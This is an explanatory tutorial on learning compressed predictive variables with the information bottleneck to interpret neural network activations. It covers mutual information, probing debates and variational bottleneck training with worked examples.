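# Learning compressed variables that keep predictive information, as a way to interpret neural networks

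## What a compressed predictive variable is

A compressed predictive variable is a small quantity, computed from a much larger one, that still predicts a third quantity, called the target. In the study of neural networks, the large quantity is usually a set of activations, the numbers a network computes inside its layers for a given input. The target may be the correct label for the input, the network's own output or the state of a later layer. Researchers train an encoder, usually a small neural network, to turn the activations into the compressed variable, and then study that variable in place of the activations.

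Researchers compress activations because there are too many to read. A language model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each computes 131,072 activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, and most questions about the model don't require all of them. Suppose we want to know why a model classed a film review as favourable. The activations vary with the review's length, its spelling and the director's name, and much of this variation may have no bearing on the answer. A summary that leaves it out would be much easier to study. Making this idea exact requires a measure of how much information one quantity carries about another, which information theory provides.

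In what follows X is whatever the encoder compresses, Y is the target and Z is the compressed variable.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

As a toy example, let X be two fair coin tosses, written as two bits. Let Y equal the first bit with probability 0.9 and its opposite with probability 0.1. The second bit is independent of Y. X therefore resembles a very small set of activations, only half of which are relevant to the target Y.

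Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave the standard measure of uncertainty, entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the values that Y can take. A fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit, and the pair X therefore has 2. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, since its outcome is seldom a surprise. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

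I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

In the toy case, Y has 1 bit of entropy, which falls to 0.469 bits once X is known, so I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits. Guessing Y from the first bit is right 90 per cent of the time, but knowing X removes little more than half of the uncertainty about Y.

Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. It also stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of either variable (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*). A tidy code and a version scrambled by a one-to-one relabelling therefore carry the same information about Y, so a high I(Z;Y) does not guarantee that a person can make sense of Z.

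One more quantity recurs in almost every training objective in this field. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same values:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)].

The divergence is the average penalty, in bits, for forecasting with q when the truth is p. If the truth is 90/10 and the forecast is 50/50, the penalty is 0.531 bits. If the truth is 50/50 and the forecast is 90/10, it is 0.737 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is the average divergence between the forecast of Y given X and the forecast of Y without it. In the toy case it is also 0.531 bits, because every value of X moves the forecast from 50/50 to 90/10 or 10/90.

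### What processing cannot add, and what it need not lose

An encoder computes Z from X, possibly with some added noise, and has no other access to Y. The three variables then form a Markov chain, Y–X–Z: for anyone who already knows X, learning Z brings no further news of Y. This is no hypothesis about the data, because it follows from how the encoder works. (Its weights may well depend on the targets in the training set. The chain requires only that the encoder has no access to the target of the input at hand.)

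From the chain comes the data-processing inequality. Because Z adds nothing to X, the information that X holds about Y splits into two parts:

I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z).

The last term is the information about Y that is in X but missing from Z. It can't be negative, so I(Z;Y) never exceeds I(X;Y). Swapping Y and Z in the same argument shows that I(Z;Y) never exceeds I(X;Z) either, so if Z has a third of a bit of information about X, it has at most a third of a bit about Y.

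The data processing inequality limits the amount of information but doesn't measure how hard that information is to use. The late layers of an image classifier hold no more information about the label than the pixels do, yet a simple rule can predict the label from the late layers and not from the pixels.

When I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), Z keeps all the information X has about Y, and statisticians call Z a sufficient statistic of X for Y. For example, in a series of tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias because the order of the tosses adds no information about it. A sufficient statistic need not compress X, since Z can equal X, as *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so it has the least information about X of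 them all.

When X has finitely many values, we can construct a minimal sufficient statistic Z by grouping two values of X together exactly when they give the same forecast of Y, and letting Z be the label of the group. In the toy case, 00 and 01 form one group and 10 and 11 form the other, so Z is the first bit.

The minimal sufficient statistic of a network's activations rarely compresses them much. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) states that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for very special distributions. That is slightly too strong, since some minimal sufficient statistic always exists under mild conditions, but only in special cases is it small. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy say more carefully that outside one class of distributions, the exponential families, the dimension of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample size. In a classifier,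 if Y is a label drawn from the network's output probabilities, two inputs belong in one group only if those probabilities are exactly equal, which almost never happens. The minimal sufficient statistic is then the full list of output probabilities, which the researcher already had. A useful summary therefore has to discard some information about Y, and the problem is choosing what to discard.

### The information bottleneck

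In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) turned this problem into an optimisation. Their leading example is speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so one can compress a recording enormously without losing the words. Rate-distortion theory, the classical theory of lossy compression, requires the user to supply a distortion function, a rule for how bad each error is. Nobody knows the correct one for speech. Tishby and colleagues replaced this function with a second variable that determines what is relevant. If that variable is the transcript, the compression should keep the words. Using the speaker's identity instead would require a different summary of the same recording.

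So a compressed variable of a layer is always defined for a given target. Much of the later difficulty in interpreting these variables comes from the choice of target.

Their objective, in the present notation, is to choose the encoder p(z|x) that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

Here β multiplies the prediction term, and a larger β means a more detailed Z. Much of the later literature on neural networks puts the weight on the other term, and Goldfeld and Polyanskiy use both forms within one tutorial. From this point on β weights compression:

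maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

A larger β now means more compression, and each value is the reciprocal of the corresponding value in the 1999 paper. A bit of information about X is worth keeping only if it provides at least β bits about Y. It can never provide more than one, by the data-processing inequality, so the best Z is a constant for any β above 1. An equivalent formulation without β minimises I(X;Z) subject to I(Z;Y) being at least some chosen amount. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy trace essentially this problem back to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, which had a quite different purpose.

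Tishby and colleagues also derived the form that the best encoder must take. With the divergence in nats, it is

p(z|x) = p(z)/N(x) · exp[ −D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ) / β ],

where N(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponent compares two forecasts of Y, one made from the input x and one made from the code z. The worse the code's forecast fits the input, the less often the encoder uses that code for it. KL divergence thus takes the place of the missing distortion function, and nobody had to choose it: it comes out of the optimisation. In the toy case with β = 0.60 and two codes, the rule makes the code that matches the first bit four times as likely as the other code. The resulting Z is the first bit flipped with probability 0.2. The second bit has no influence, because it makes no difference to the forecast.

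The formula is circular, since p(z) and p(y|z) depend on the encoder. Tishby and colleagues solve it by repeatedly updating the encoder, p(z) and p(y|z) in turn. They prove that this procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best solution. The procedure also needs the joint distribution of X and Y as a table of known probabilities. No such table exists for the activations of a large network, so practical work relies on a variational loss, a trainable substitute that bounds both information terms.

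According to *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019), the formal link between the bottleneck and minimal sufficient statistics fails when X is continuous, as activations are. Part of the reason is that a single real number has unlimited digits, so an encoder that computes a smooth function of X without noise ordinarily has infinite I(X;Z), whether it keeps one direction of X or a thousand. The compression term can't rank such encoders, so encoders for activations add noise to Z or restrict it to a finite list of codes. The number of bits in Z therefore depends partly on that design.

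### The information plane

A good encoder keeps I(X;Z) low and I(Z;Y) high. Each encoder is a point on what Tishby and colleagues called the information plane, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical. Some encoders for the toy case have the following values.

| Z | Cost, I(X;Z), in bits | Yield, I(Z;Y), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 |
| First bit, flipped with probability 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.173 |
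| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.811 | 0.172 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.531 |
| Second bit | 1 | 0 |
| Both bits | 2 | 0.531 |

When Z is the noisy bit, a flip probability of 0.2 leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the first bit, so Z carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about it. Z and Y are separated by two possible flips, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and they disagree when exactly one flip occurs, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The entropy of a 26/74 coin is 0.827 bits, so Z carries 1 − 0.827 = 0.173 bits of information about Y.

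Each Z can be plotted as a point, with its information about X on the horizontal axis and its information about Y on the vertical axis. The constant is at the origin. No point can lie above the diagonal, where the two quantities are equal, or above a height of 0.531, the information that X has about Y. The best possible encoders form a curve that rises from the origin through the noisy bit at (0.278, 0.173) to the first bit at (1, 0.531). The curve then runs flat to the point for both bits, which keeps one more bit of information about X but no more about Y. The second bit is at (1, 0), because it has as much information about X as the first bit but none about Y. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) contains a result that, for a fair bit observed through a symmetric flip, the best Z with any given amount of information about X is that bit with some further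 flip probability, which implies that the noisy bit is on the curve.

The entry for "whether both bits are 1" shows that the variable that is easier to describe does not always score better on the bottleneck objective. It is a definite yes-or-no variable, and a person would find it easier to state than a noisy copy of a bit. But it keeps nearly three times as much information as the noisy bit and practically the same amount of predictive information, because most of what it keeps is about the irrelevant toss. The noisy bit therefore scores better at any positive β.

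The slope of the curve at each point is the β that selects it. In the toy case, the slope is 0.64 at the origin and falls towards zero as Z approaches an exact copy of the first bit. If β is 0.64 or more, the best Z is a constant. At β = 0.60, the best Z is a copy of the first bit flipped with probability 0.2. At β = 0.50, the flip probability is down to about 0.05, and Z keeps about 0.41 bits of predictive information while holding 0.70 bits about the input. Along the whole curve, each additional bit about the input adds less predictive information than the one before, and most of the change in Z happens within a narrow range of β.

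The number 0.64 is the square of 0.8, the correlation between the first bit and Y. The same rule holds for the one continuous case with a full solution, in which X and Y are jointly Gaussian. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that the best Z is then a noisy linear projection of X onto the directions most correlated with Y, which canonical correlation analysis finds. Each direction enters when β falls below its squared correlation. In their illustration, the squared correlations are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The best Z is pure noise when β is above 0.9, has one direction when β is between 0.9 and 0.5, and gains another as β falls below each remaining value, though the information in Z changes smoothly throughout.

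Researchers have also plotted the layers of ordinary networks on this plane to support a disputed claim that networks compress their inputs on their own during training. Whether they do depends heavily on how one measures information. Using a separately trained encoder does not require the claim to be true.

### Principal components, sparse autoencoders and probes

Other methods also simplify activations, and they differ mainly in what they preserve. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which X varies most, without reference to any target. If a network stored the second bit of the toy case at ten times the scale of the first, the leading principal component would be the second bit, which would account for 99 per cent of the variance but carry no information about Y.

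*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by what Z must predict and what constraint it is under, which is a convenient way to describe the other two methods. A sparse autoencoder must reconstruct X itself, under a penalty that keeps most entries of Z at zero for any one input. It would have to represent both bits, since both are part of X, and its Z often has more entries than X. A probe is a small model that predicts Y from the activations. The scheme classes it as plain target prediction, with the bottleneck's target but without its constraint. A probe on the toy activations would reach 90 per cent accuracy, which would show that X contains information about Y. But its training does not penalise information about X, so an intermediate layer of the probe could also carry the second bit. The bottleneck's objective does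 penalise that information, so the best Z leaves the second bit out.

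## Choosing what to compress and what it must predict

Before training an encoder, a researcher has to choose X and Y. This choice determines what the result can show about the network, because the best Z depends only on β and the joint distribution of X and Y. Properties of the network affect the best Z only if they change that distribution. For example, if X is the raw input and Y is the true label, the distribution doesn't depend on the network, so the best Z would be the same even if the network had never been trained.

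### Candidates for X

When X is the raw input and Y is the network's output, Z summarises the features of the input that predict the output. Two networks that compute the same function have the same best Z even if their internal workings differ, so Z doesn't show how a network computes its output.

To study a network's internals, researchers usually take X, the variable to compress, to be the activations of one layer. A language model has a separate activation vector for each token, so they must also pick a position. In most current language models, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. One vector is easy to compress, but the network may also use the vectors at earlier positions to predict the next word. If a single vector predicts the target badly, the information may still be elsewhere in the network, or in that vector in a form the encoder can't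 extract.

X can also be a block of activations that spans several layers and tokens. *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compresses blocks as large as every layer's output over a whole prefix. These blocks grow with the text, so the encoder is a transformer, which accepts inputs of any length. It turns each block into one entry from a codebook, which is a finite list of learned vectors. Z can then summarise a long stretch of computation, but Z alone doesn't show which layer or token supplied the information.

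### Candidates for Y

The target matters at least as much. In experiments on the CausalVerse benchmark, Li and colleagues found that a constraint on Z worked much better with some targets than with others. The main choices of target also support different claims about a network.

| Target Y | A predictive Z supports the claim that | It does not establish that |
|---|---|---|
| True label | X has information useful for the task | the network's answers rest on that information |
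| Property that people have labelled, such as part of speech | X differs between inputs that differ in the property | the network learned the property or uses it |
| The network's own output | certain distinctions in X predict what the network does | those distinctions cause the output, or that the output is right |
| A later internal state | certain features of the earlier state predict the later one | those features affect the output |
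| The future of a sequence | X has information about what comes next | the network has planned it |
| X itself | Z retains enough to rebuild most of X | Z retains what predicts anything else |

The two-bit example shows how much the first three can differ. Suppose the two bits are a layer's activations, and Y, which depends only on the first bit, is a class drawn from the network's output probabilities. If the researcher trains an encoder to predict a label that equals the second bit, the best Z (with β below 1) is the second bit, which has a full bit of information about the label. If the encoder must predict Y instead, the best Z is, as before, a more or less noisy copy of the first bit, with no information about the second.

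Both encoders work as intended, but it would be a mistake to cite the first as an explanation of the network's answers. Suppose the second bit is also the correct answer to the task. The layer then holds the correct answer exactly, but the network is right only half the time. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats decoding a property as a preliminary check, arguing that a model can't use a property its activations lack but may well not use one they contain.

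When the target is a later state of a transformer, predicting it can come close to reconstructing X, because each layer adds its result to a running sum and much of the later state may be a copy of the earlier one. The network's full output distribution is an exact function of its activations, which makes β harder to set. The future of a sequence is a difficult target because text is predictable. After "once upon a", any good summary of the prefix has information about the next few words, whether or not the network computed anything about them in advance.

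### Does more information mean that the network has learned more?

Human-labelled properties face a more basic objection, which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues raised about probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They interpret a probe for part of speech as an estimate of the mutual information between a language model's activations and the part of speech, and argue that we already know this quantity without examining the model.

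Call the sentence S, the activations A and the property Y. The model computes A from S alone, so by the data-processing inequality I(A;Y) ≤ I(S;Y). If no two sentences produce the same activations, S can in principle be computed from A, and the same inequality gives I(S;Y) ≤ I(A;Y), so the two amounts are equal for any property. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that even an arbitrary code that gives every sentence its own number would hold as much information about grammar as the activations of BERT, the model Pimentel and colleagues studied.

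The weak point looks like the assumption that no two sentences share their activations. Pimentel and colleagues defend it by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, which makes a coincidence seem unlikely without ruling one out. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved it for the left-to-right transformers behind most current language models, a class that doesn't include BERT. With random initial weights, smooth activation functions and any finite number of ordinary training steps, different prompts give different states at the last token with probability one. Billions of comparisons across six language models produced no collision. (Someone could still construct one, for example by giving two words identical embeddings.)

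The proof holds both before and after training, so an untrained transformer has exactly as much information about nouns and verbs as a trained one. This makes the objection stronger than it was in 2020. Even if some activations did coincide, the first half of the argument would still hold.

Actual probes fall short of these theoretical amounts. Pimentel and colleagues trained powerful probes on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared them with probes on fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. For part of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, by at most 0.27 bits. In Basque it was 0.06 bits lower. Under their assumption that BERT's activations determine the word, the true amount can't be lower, so the probe failed to extract some of the information present. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar distinction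 about reading a prompt back from a model's activations, where there is a single correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

### Limiting the predictor or charging for compression

One reply is to make that difficulty part of the measurement. Hewitt and colleagues compare an encrypted document with its plain text. Both have the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain text is much use to a reader without the key. They conclude that mutual information was the wrong thing to estimate, and ask how well a restricted family of predictors, such as linear models, can do. They build on the theory of usable information from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020). That paper, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, describes usable information as violating the data-processing inequality. It is clearer to say, as *Data Checklist* (2024) does,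 that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

This reply answers the objection, because trained and untrained networks can now get different scores. But the score depends on which predictors the researcher allows, and Pimentel and colleagues had already warned that "simple" is hard to define, since a network with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is wide enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept this dependence and treat the choice of predictors as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property.

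Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, allow complex probes but penalise their complexity. Their score is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. They tested it on ELMo, an earlier language model, using real parts of speech and a control task that gave each word a random tag. On the word-embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3 per cent against 93.7), but they took more bits to transmit (267 kilobits against 163). In a second experiment, they replaced the weights above the embeddings with random ones. Accuracy at the first layer above the embeddings fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, while the description length rose from 209 to 273 kilobits. This is good evidence that training makes parts of speech easier to extract, which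 measuring mutual information could not have shown.

The bottleneck instead penalizes the information that Z keeps about X, but this penalty alone does not answer Pimentel and colleagues. If the activations identify the sentence, we can adapt any encoder that works on sentences to work on activations by first recovering the sentence and then applying the original encoder. The two encoders have the same I(X;Z) and the same I(Z;Y). The input and the activations therefore have the same best curve on the information plane, and so do a trained and an untrained network.

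Z has the same problem. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) constructs two networks with identical bottleneck scores. Both keep all the information about a two-class label. In one, a threshold at 0.5 separates the classes perfectly and recovers 1 bit. In the other, the same threshold recovers nothing, because each side contains equal shares of both classes. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) therefore restricts the predictor in both terms of the objective. Z must let a chosen family of predictors recover the label, and must prevent that family from telling apart examples with the same label. The paper also notes that a common trainable bound on I(Z;Y) is already the score of a limited predictor. So when a bottleneck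 does distinguish a trained network from an untrained one in practice, it does so because its encoder and predictor are limited, not because of β.

Taking the target from the network avoids part of the objection. If the activations identify the input, the best Z for predicting part of speech is the same for every network, because it depends only on the language. The best Z for predicting a network's own output depends on the network, because it groups together the inputs that the network treats alike. A human label can't supply that grouping. The total information about the output still doesn't distinguish one layer from another, since the activations over all tokens at any layer determine the output.

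### Why reconstruction does not protect prediction

An autoencoder trains Z to reconstruct the activations X. If the reconstruction were perfect, Z would contain everything that matters in X. But any compression introduces some error, and squared error measures the size of what was lost, regardless of its effect on the output.

Suppose a layer has 100 independent activations, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network's answer is the sign of the first. The compressed variable Z can hold 99 of the activations.

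- Drop the first activation: reconstruction error 1 out of 100, I(Z;Y) = 0 bits.
- Drop the second activation: reconstruction error 1 out of 100, I(Z;Y) = 1 bit.

Both versions of Z preserve 99 per cent of the variance and have the same training loss. If the first activation were ±0.5, dropping it would add only 0.25 to the loss, and training would favour the version of Z that discards the information needed for the answer.

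*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) compares image classifiers trained on the directions that explain most of the pixel variance with those trained on the directions that explain least. The low-variance directions gave higher test accuracy at every level of filtering. This result may not fully carry over to activations, since training may enlarge the directions that a network relies on. Researchers who use reconstruction assume that training has done this.

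Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train their codes to reconstruct blocks of activations, and only then measure the information that the codes for different blocks share. They want to discard small variations caused by token position or normalisation, which they consider irrelevant to planning. But training for reconstruction discards small variations of every kind. If two codes share little information, either the blocks are nearly unrelated or the autoencoder dropped what connected them. They interpret their results cautiously, comparing values only within an experiment and not treating the codes as meaningful in themselves.

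Changing the target removes the bet. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) keeps the sparse autoencoder's penalty on Z but replaces its squared reconstruction error. The method puts the reconstruction in place of the original activations, runs the rest of the frozen network, and minimises

D(ŷ‖y) + φ Σ|zᵢ|,

where y is the network's original output distribution, ŷ is the distribution after the replacement and φ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with 100 activations, losing the first would now change the output and raise the loss, while losing the second would cost nothing.

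### What to fix before training

- **The claim.** Write down the sentence about the network that the result is meant to support, and choose Y to match it. A claim about behaviour needs the network's output as its target.
- **The exact X.** Specify the layers and token positions, and check whether Y depends on anything outside them.
- **The exact Y.** "The network's output" could mean its most probable class, a class drawn from its probabilities or the whole distribution, and each has a different amount of information to keep.
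- **The encoder and predictor.** Use the same architectures and training budget for every layer under comparison, and run them on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network too.
- **The data distribution.** Every information value depends on which inputs the researcher samples. If the two bits of the toy example always agreed in the data, the second bit would also have 0.531 bits of information about the output, and an encoder could keep either one. The held-out data should come from the same distribution as the training data, an assumption that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) identifies as implicit in estimates of usable information.

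## Training a continuous encoder

For real activations, the bottleneck objective contains two distributions that can't be computed exactly: p(y|z), the correct forecast of the target from the code, and p(z), the distribution of codes over all inputs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced each with an approximation that a neural network can learn. This method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), remains a standard way to train an encoder that outputs a vector of real numbers.

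### The two bounds

The VIB encoder p(z|x) maps an activation vector to a distribution over codes. The decoder q(y|z) predicts the target from a code and stands in for p(y|z). A reference distribution r(z) stands in for p(z). The researcher can fix r(z) in advance or train it with the encoder and decoder.

Write E[·] for the average over the data and the encoder's noise, with natural logarithms. By definition I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)]. Putting the decoder in place of the correct forecast gives

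I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)] + E[ D( p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z) ) ].

The last term can't be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. The slack in the bound is exactly that term, the average divergence between the correct forecast and the decoder's. H(Y) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. What remains is cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for a classifier. (*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) instead replaces H(Y) with the entropy of the decoder's own forecasts. That entropy changes during training, so the modified loss also rewards less confident forecasts.)

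For the compression term, the reference distribution gives

E[ D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ] = I(X;Z) + D( p(z) ‖ r(z) ).

The left side, known as the rate, is an upper bound on I(X;Z). Its slack is the divergence between the actual distribution of codes and the reference. Combining the two bounds gives the loss to minimise:

J = E[ −log q(y|z) ] + β E[ D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ].

The true objective, I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z), equals H(Y) − J plus the decoder's slack plus β times the reference's slack. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that the bound is exact when the decoder and the reference match the true distributions. Otherwise, J may fall because the code improved or only because the bound tightened, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

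*On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) points out that the decoder adds a second Markov chain, X–Z–Y, to the original Y–X–Z. Under this second chain, X provides no further information about Y once Z is known. The data seldom satisfy this exactly, and I(X;Y|Z) measures the predictive information lost in compression. The cross-entropy includes both this loss and the decoder's error in approximating p(Y|Z), so a poor prediction can come from either.

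### Calculating the rate

Most encoders output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of Z, and most references are a standard normal distribution. The divergence for one dimension is then

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

With a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is ½ (2.25 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 1.443 nats, or 2.08 bits. Moving the mean away from zero accounts for 1.125 nats, and narrowing the noise accounts for the other 0.318. If the dimensions have independent noise, their divergences add.

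The rate is the number of bits used to encode one input, which can be much larger than the information the code carries about that input. Suppose X has two equally likely values, which the encoder maps to means of 1.5 and −1.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rate is 2.08 bits. But X has only 1 bit of entropy, and I(X;Z) is about 0.99 bits because the two bell curves hardly overlap. The remaining 1.09 bits are slack, because the codes gather around 1.5 and −1.5 while the reference puts most of its probability near zero. A learned reference made of the two bell curves in equal shares would remove all of this slack.

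The fixed reference also affects the form of Z. Multiplying every code by ten changes neither mutual information but does change the rate. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) describes the compression term as a regulariser that favours spherically symmetric codes and sets their scale. The term does not fix their orientation, because rotating all the codes leaves the rate unchanged, so a single coordinate of Z need not correspond to any one property of the input.

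### The training procedure

For the activations of a frozen network, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the network on the data and save the activations X with the targets Y. Set some inputs aside for testing, and rescale the activations so that their directions have similar variance.
2. Pass a batch of activations through the encoder, a small network with 2K outputs. The first K are the means. Apply the softplus function, log(1 + eᵃ), to the others to get K positive standard deviations.
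3. Draw K independent standard normal numbers ε and compute z = μ + σε, dimension by dimension.
4. Pass z to the decoder to get a forecast of Y.
5. Compute J: the average of −log q(y|z) over the batch, plus β times the average rate.
6. Update the encoder and decoder by gradient descent, along with the reference if it is a learned one. Leave the original network's weights alone.
7. Repeat from step 2, and record the cross-entropy and the rate separately on the held-out inputs.

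Step 3 is the reparameterisation trick. The random number ε doesn't depend on the encoder's weights, so gradients pass through μ and σ as usual. If we drew z directly from the encoder's distribution, there would be no obvious way to compute how changing the weights changes the sample. Alemi and colleagues note that a single sample per input gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

For a class label, the decoder outputs a probability for each class. For a continuous target, such as a later internal state, *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) uses a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, which turns the prediction term into squared error. The balance between prediction and compression then depends on the target's units as well as on β.

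### The original experiments

Alemi and colleagues wanted networks that generalise better and resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. They were not trying to interpret networks. They first tested VIB on MNIST, a dataset of images of handwritten digits, with the 784 pixel values as X and the digit as Y. The encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, Z had 256 dimensions, and the decoder was a logistic regression.

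With β at 0.001, VIB had a test error of 1.13 per cent, against 1.38 per cent for an ordinary network. The best earlier result that "Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" cites for that architecture was 1.17 per cent, from a penalty on overconfident predictions, but the same penalty gave 1.36 per cent in the paper's own runs. Of the 10,000 test images, VIB misclassified 25 fewer than the ordinary network and 4 fewer than the best earlier result. The paper does not claim that VIB is the best regulariser.

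The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the rate was roughly 10 to 100 bits. A digit label has at most 3.3 bits, so even the good encoders kept several times more than the label requires. Above about 0.01 the error rose steeply, because Z could no longer distinguish ten classes. Because each MNIST image has one definite label, the best Z under the exact bottleneck keeps the whole label at any β below 1. The loss of class information at such small β must therefore come from the bounds, the networks or the optimiser.

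They also trained an encoder with a two-dimensional Z and plotted the codes of 1,000 test images, drawing each image's noise as an ellipse. The classes formed separate regions, with uncertain predictions between them. As β increased, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between images. At β = 0.1, the code still predicted the digit well but carried little information about which image of that digit it came from. Past a critical value of β, the classes collapsed onto one another. The basic appeal of VIB for interpretation is that, at a suitable β, the distinctions left in Z are mostly those that matter for Y.

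In a second experiment, closer to the study of a trained network, Alemi and colleagues took a frozen image classifier with 80.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and used the 1,536 activations of its second-to-last layer as X. With β = 0.01, the compressed variable gave 80.12 per cent accuracy at a rate of about 45 bits. With β = 0, the rate exceeded 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87 per cent. So a short description of the layer is enough to predict the label almost as well as the network does. But Y was the true label, so the result does not establish that the network relies on the same 45 bits.

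Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2017), in *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, found no public code for VIB and wrote their own, but couldn't replicate the published results even after long correspondence with the researchers who reported them. Later work confirms that the method trains, but the exact error rates deserve less trust than the general pattern.

VIB is closely related to the variational autoencoder, a generative model that uses the same loss with β = 1 and the input as the target. Researchers have since applied VIB to tasks other than image classification, including training reward models, which score a language model's answers. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) derives its training loss from the same two bounds as VIB.

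### Conditioning the reference on the target

The two-input example had 1.09 bits of slack because one standard normal had to cover two separate groups of codes. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, gives each value of the target its own reference distribution, b(z|y). The method penalises I(X;Z|Y), the information that Z has about the input beyond what it has about the target. Because Z is computed from X alone,

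I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

The exact objective is therefore the bottleneck with a different weight. Fischer minimises I(X;Z|Y) − γI(Z;Y), where γ corresponds to 1/β − 1 here, so γ = 1 means β = 0.5. Only the trainable bound is new. Its compression term, the residual information, is E[log p(z|x) − log b(z|y)], which exceeds I(X;Z|Y) by the average divergence between p(z|y) and b(z|y). If Y in the example is the sign of X, each b(z|y) can match one bell curve exactly. The residual information is then zero, which is correct because Z holds no information about X beyond Y.

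A rate of 45 bits could be close to the minimum or far above it, depending on how much information is needed to predict the target. Residual information directly bounds the excess over that minimum, so zero is a useful reference point. But zero residual information doesn't help if Z has also lost information about Y.

Fischer compared the two losses on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, by training 60 models with the same encoder architecture and a four-dimensional Z. Four were ordinary networks, and the rest used seven values of β from about 0.007 to 0.73, with four models per value for each loss. The conditional version was more accurate at every β. At β = 0.5, both kinds of model held about 2.3 nats of information about the input, which is the entropy of ten equally common classes. The VIB models were noticeably less accurate there, so part of their 2.3 nats was about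 something other than the class.

*Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) suggests that an earlier version of Fischer's method did better because it did not fix the distribution of Z to a standard normal. That can't explain the Fashion-MNIST result, where VIB had a learned reference made of 240 Gaussians. Fischer more plausibly attributes the difference to VIB's reference receiving information about the target only indirectly, through the encoder. The conditional version needs an extra network that maps targets to codes, which is simple for ten classes but harder to build for a target such as a full output distribution.

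### Estimating compression from distances between codes

Kolchinsky and colleagues keep VIB's decoder and do without a reference distribution. Their encoder computes a point f(x) and adds Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² for every input. Two inputs are then distinguishable to the extent that their points are far apart relative to the noise. Leaving out a smoothing width that the method fits to the data, the estimate of I(X;Z) is

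−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp( −‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖² / 2σ² ) ].

In the two-input example, half of all pairs have a distance of 0 and the other half have a distance of 3. The exponential is 1 for the first half and about 0.00000002 for the second, so the estimate is almost exactly 1 bit, compared with a true value of 0.99 and a VIB rate of 2.08. The estimate is close to the true value whenever the codes form well-separated clusters, as they usually do when Y is a class label.

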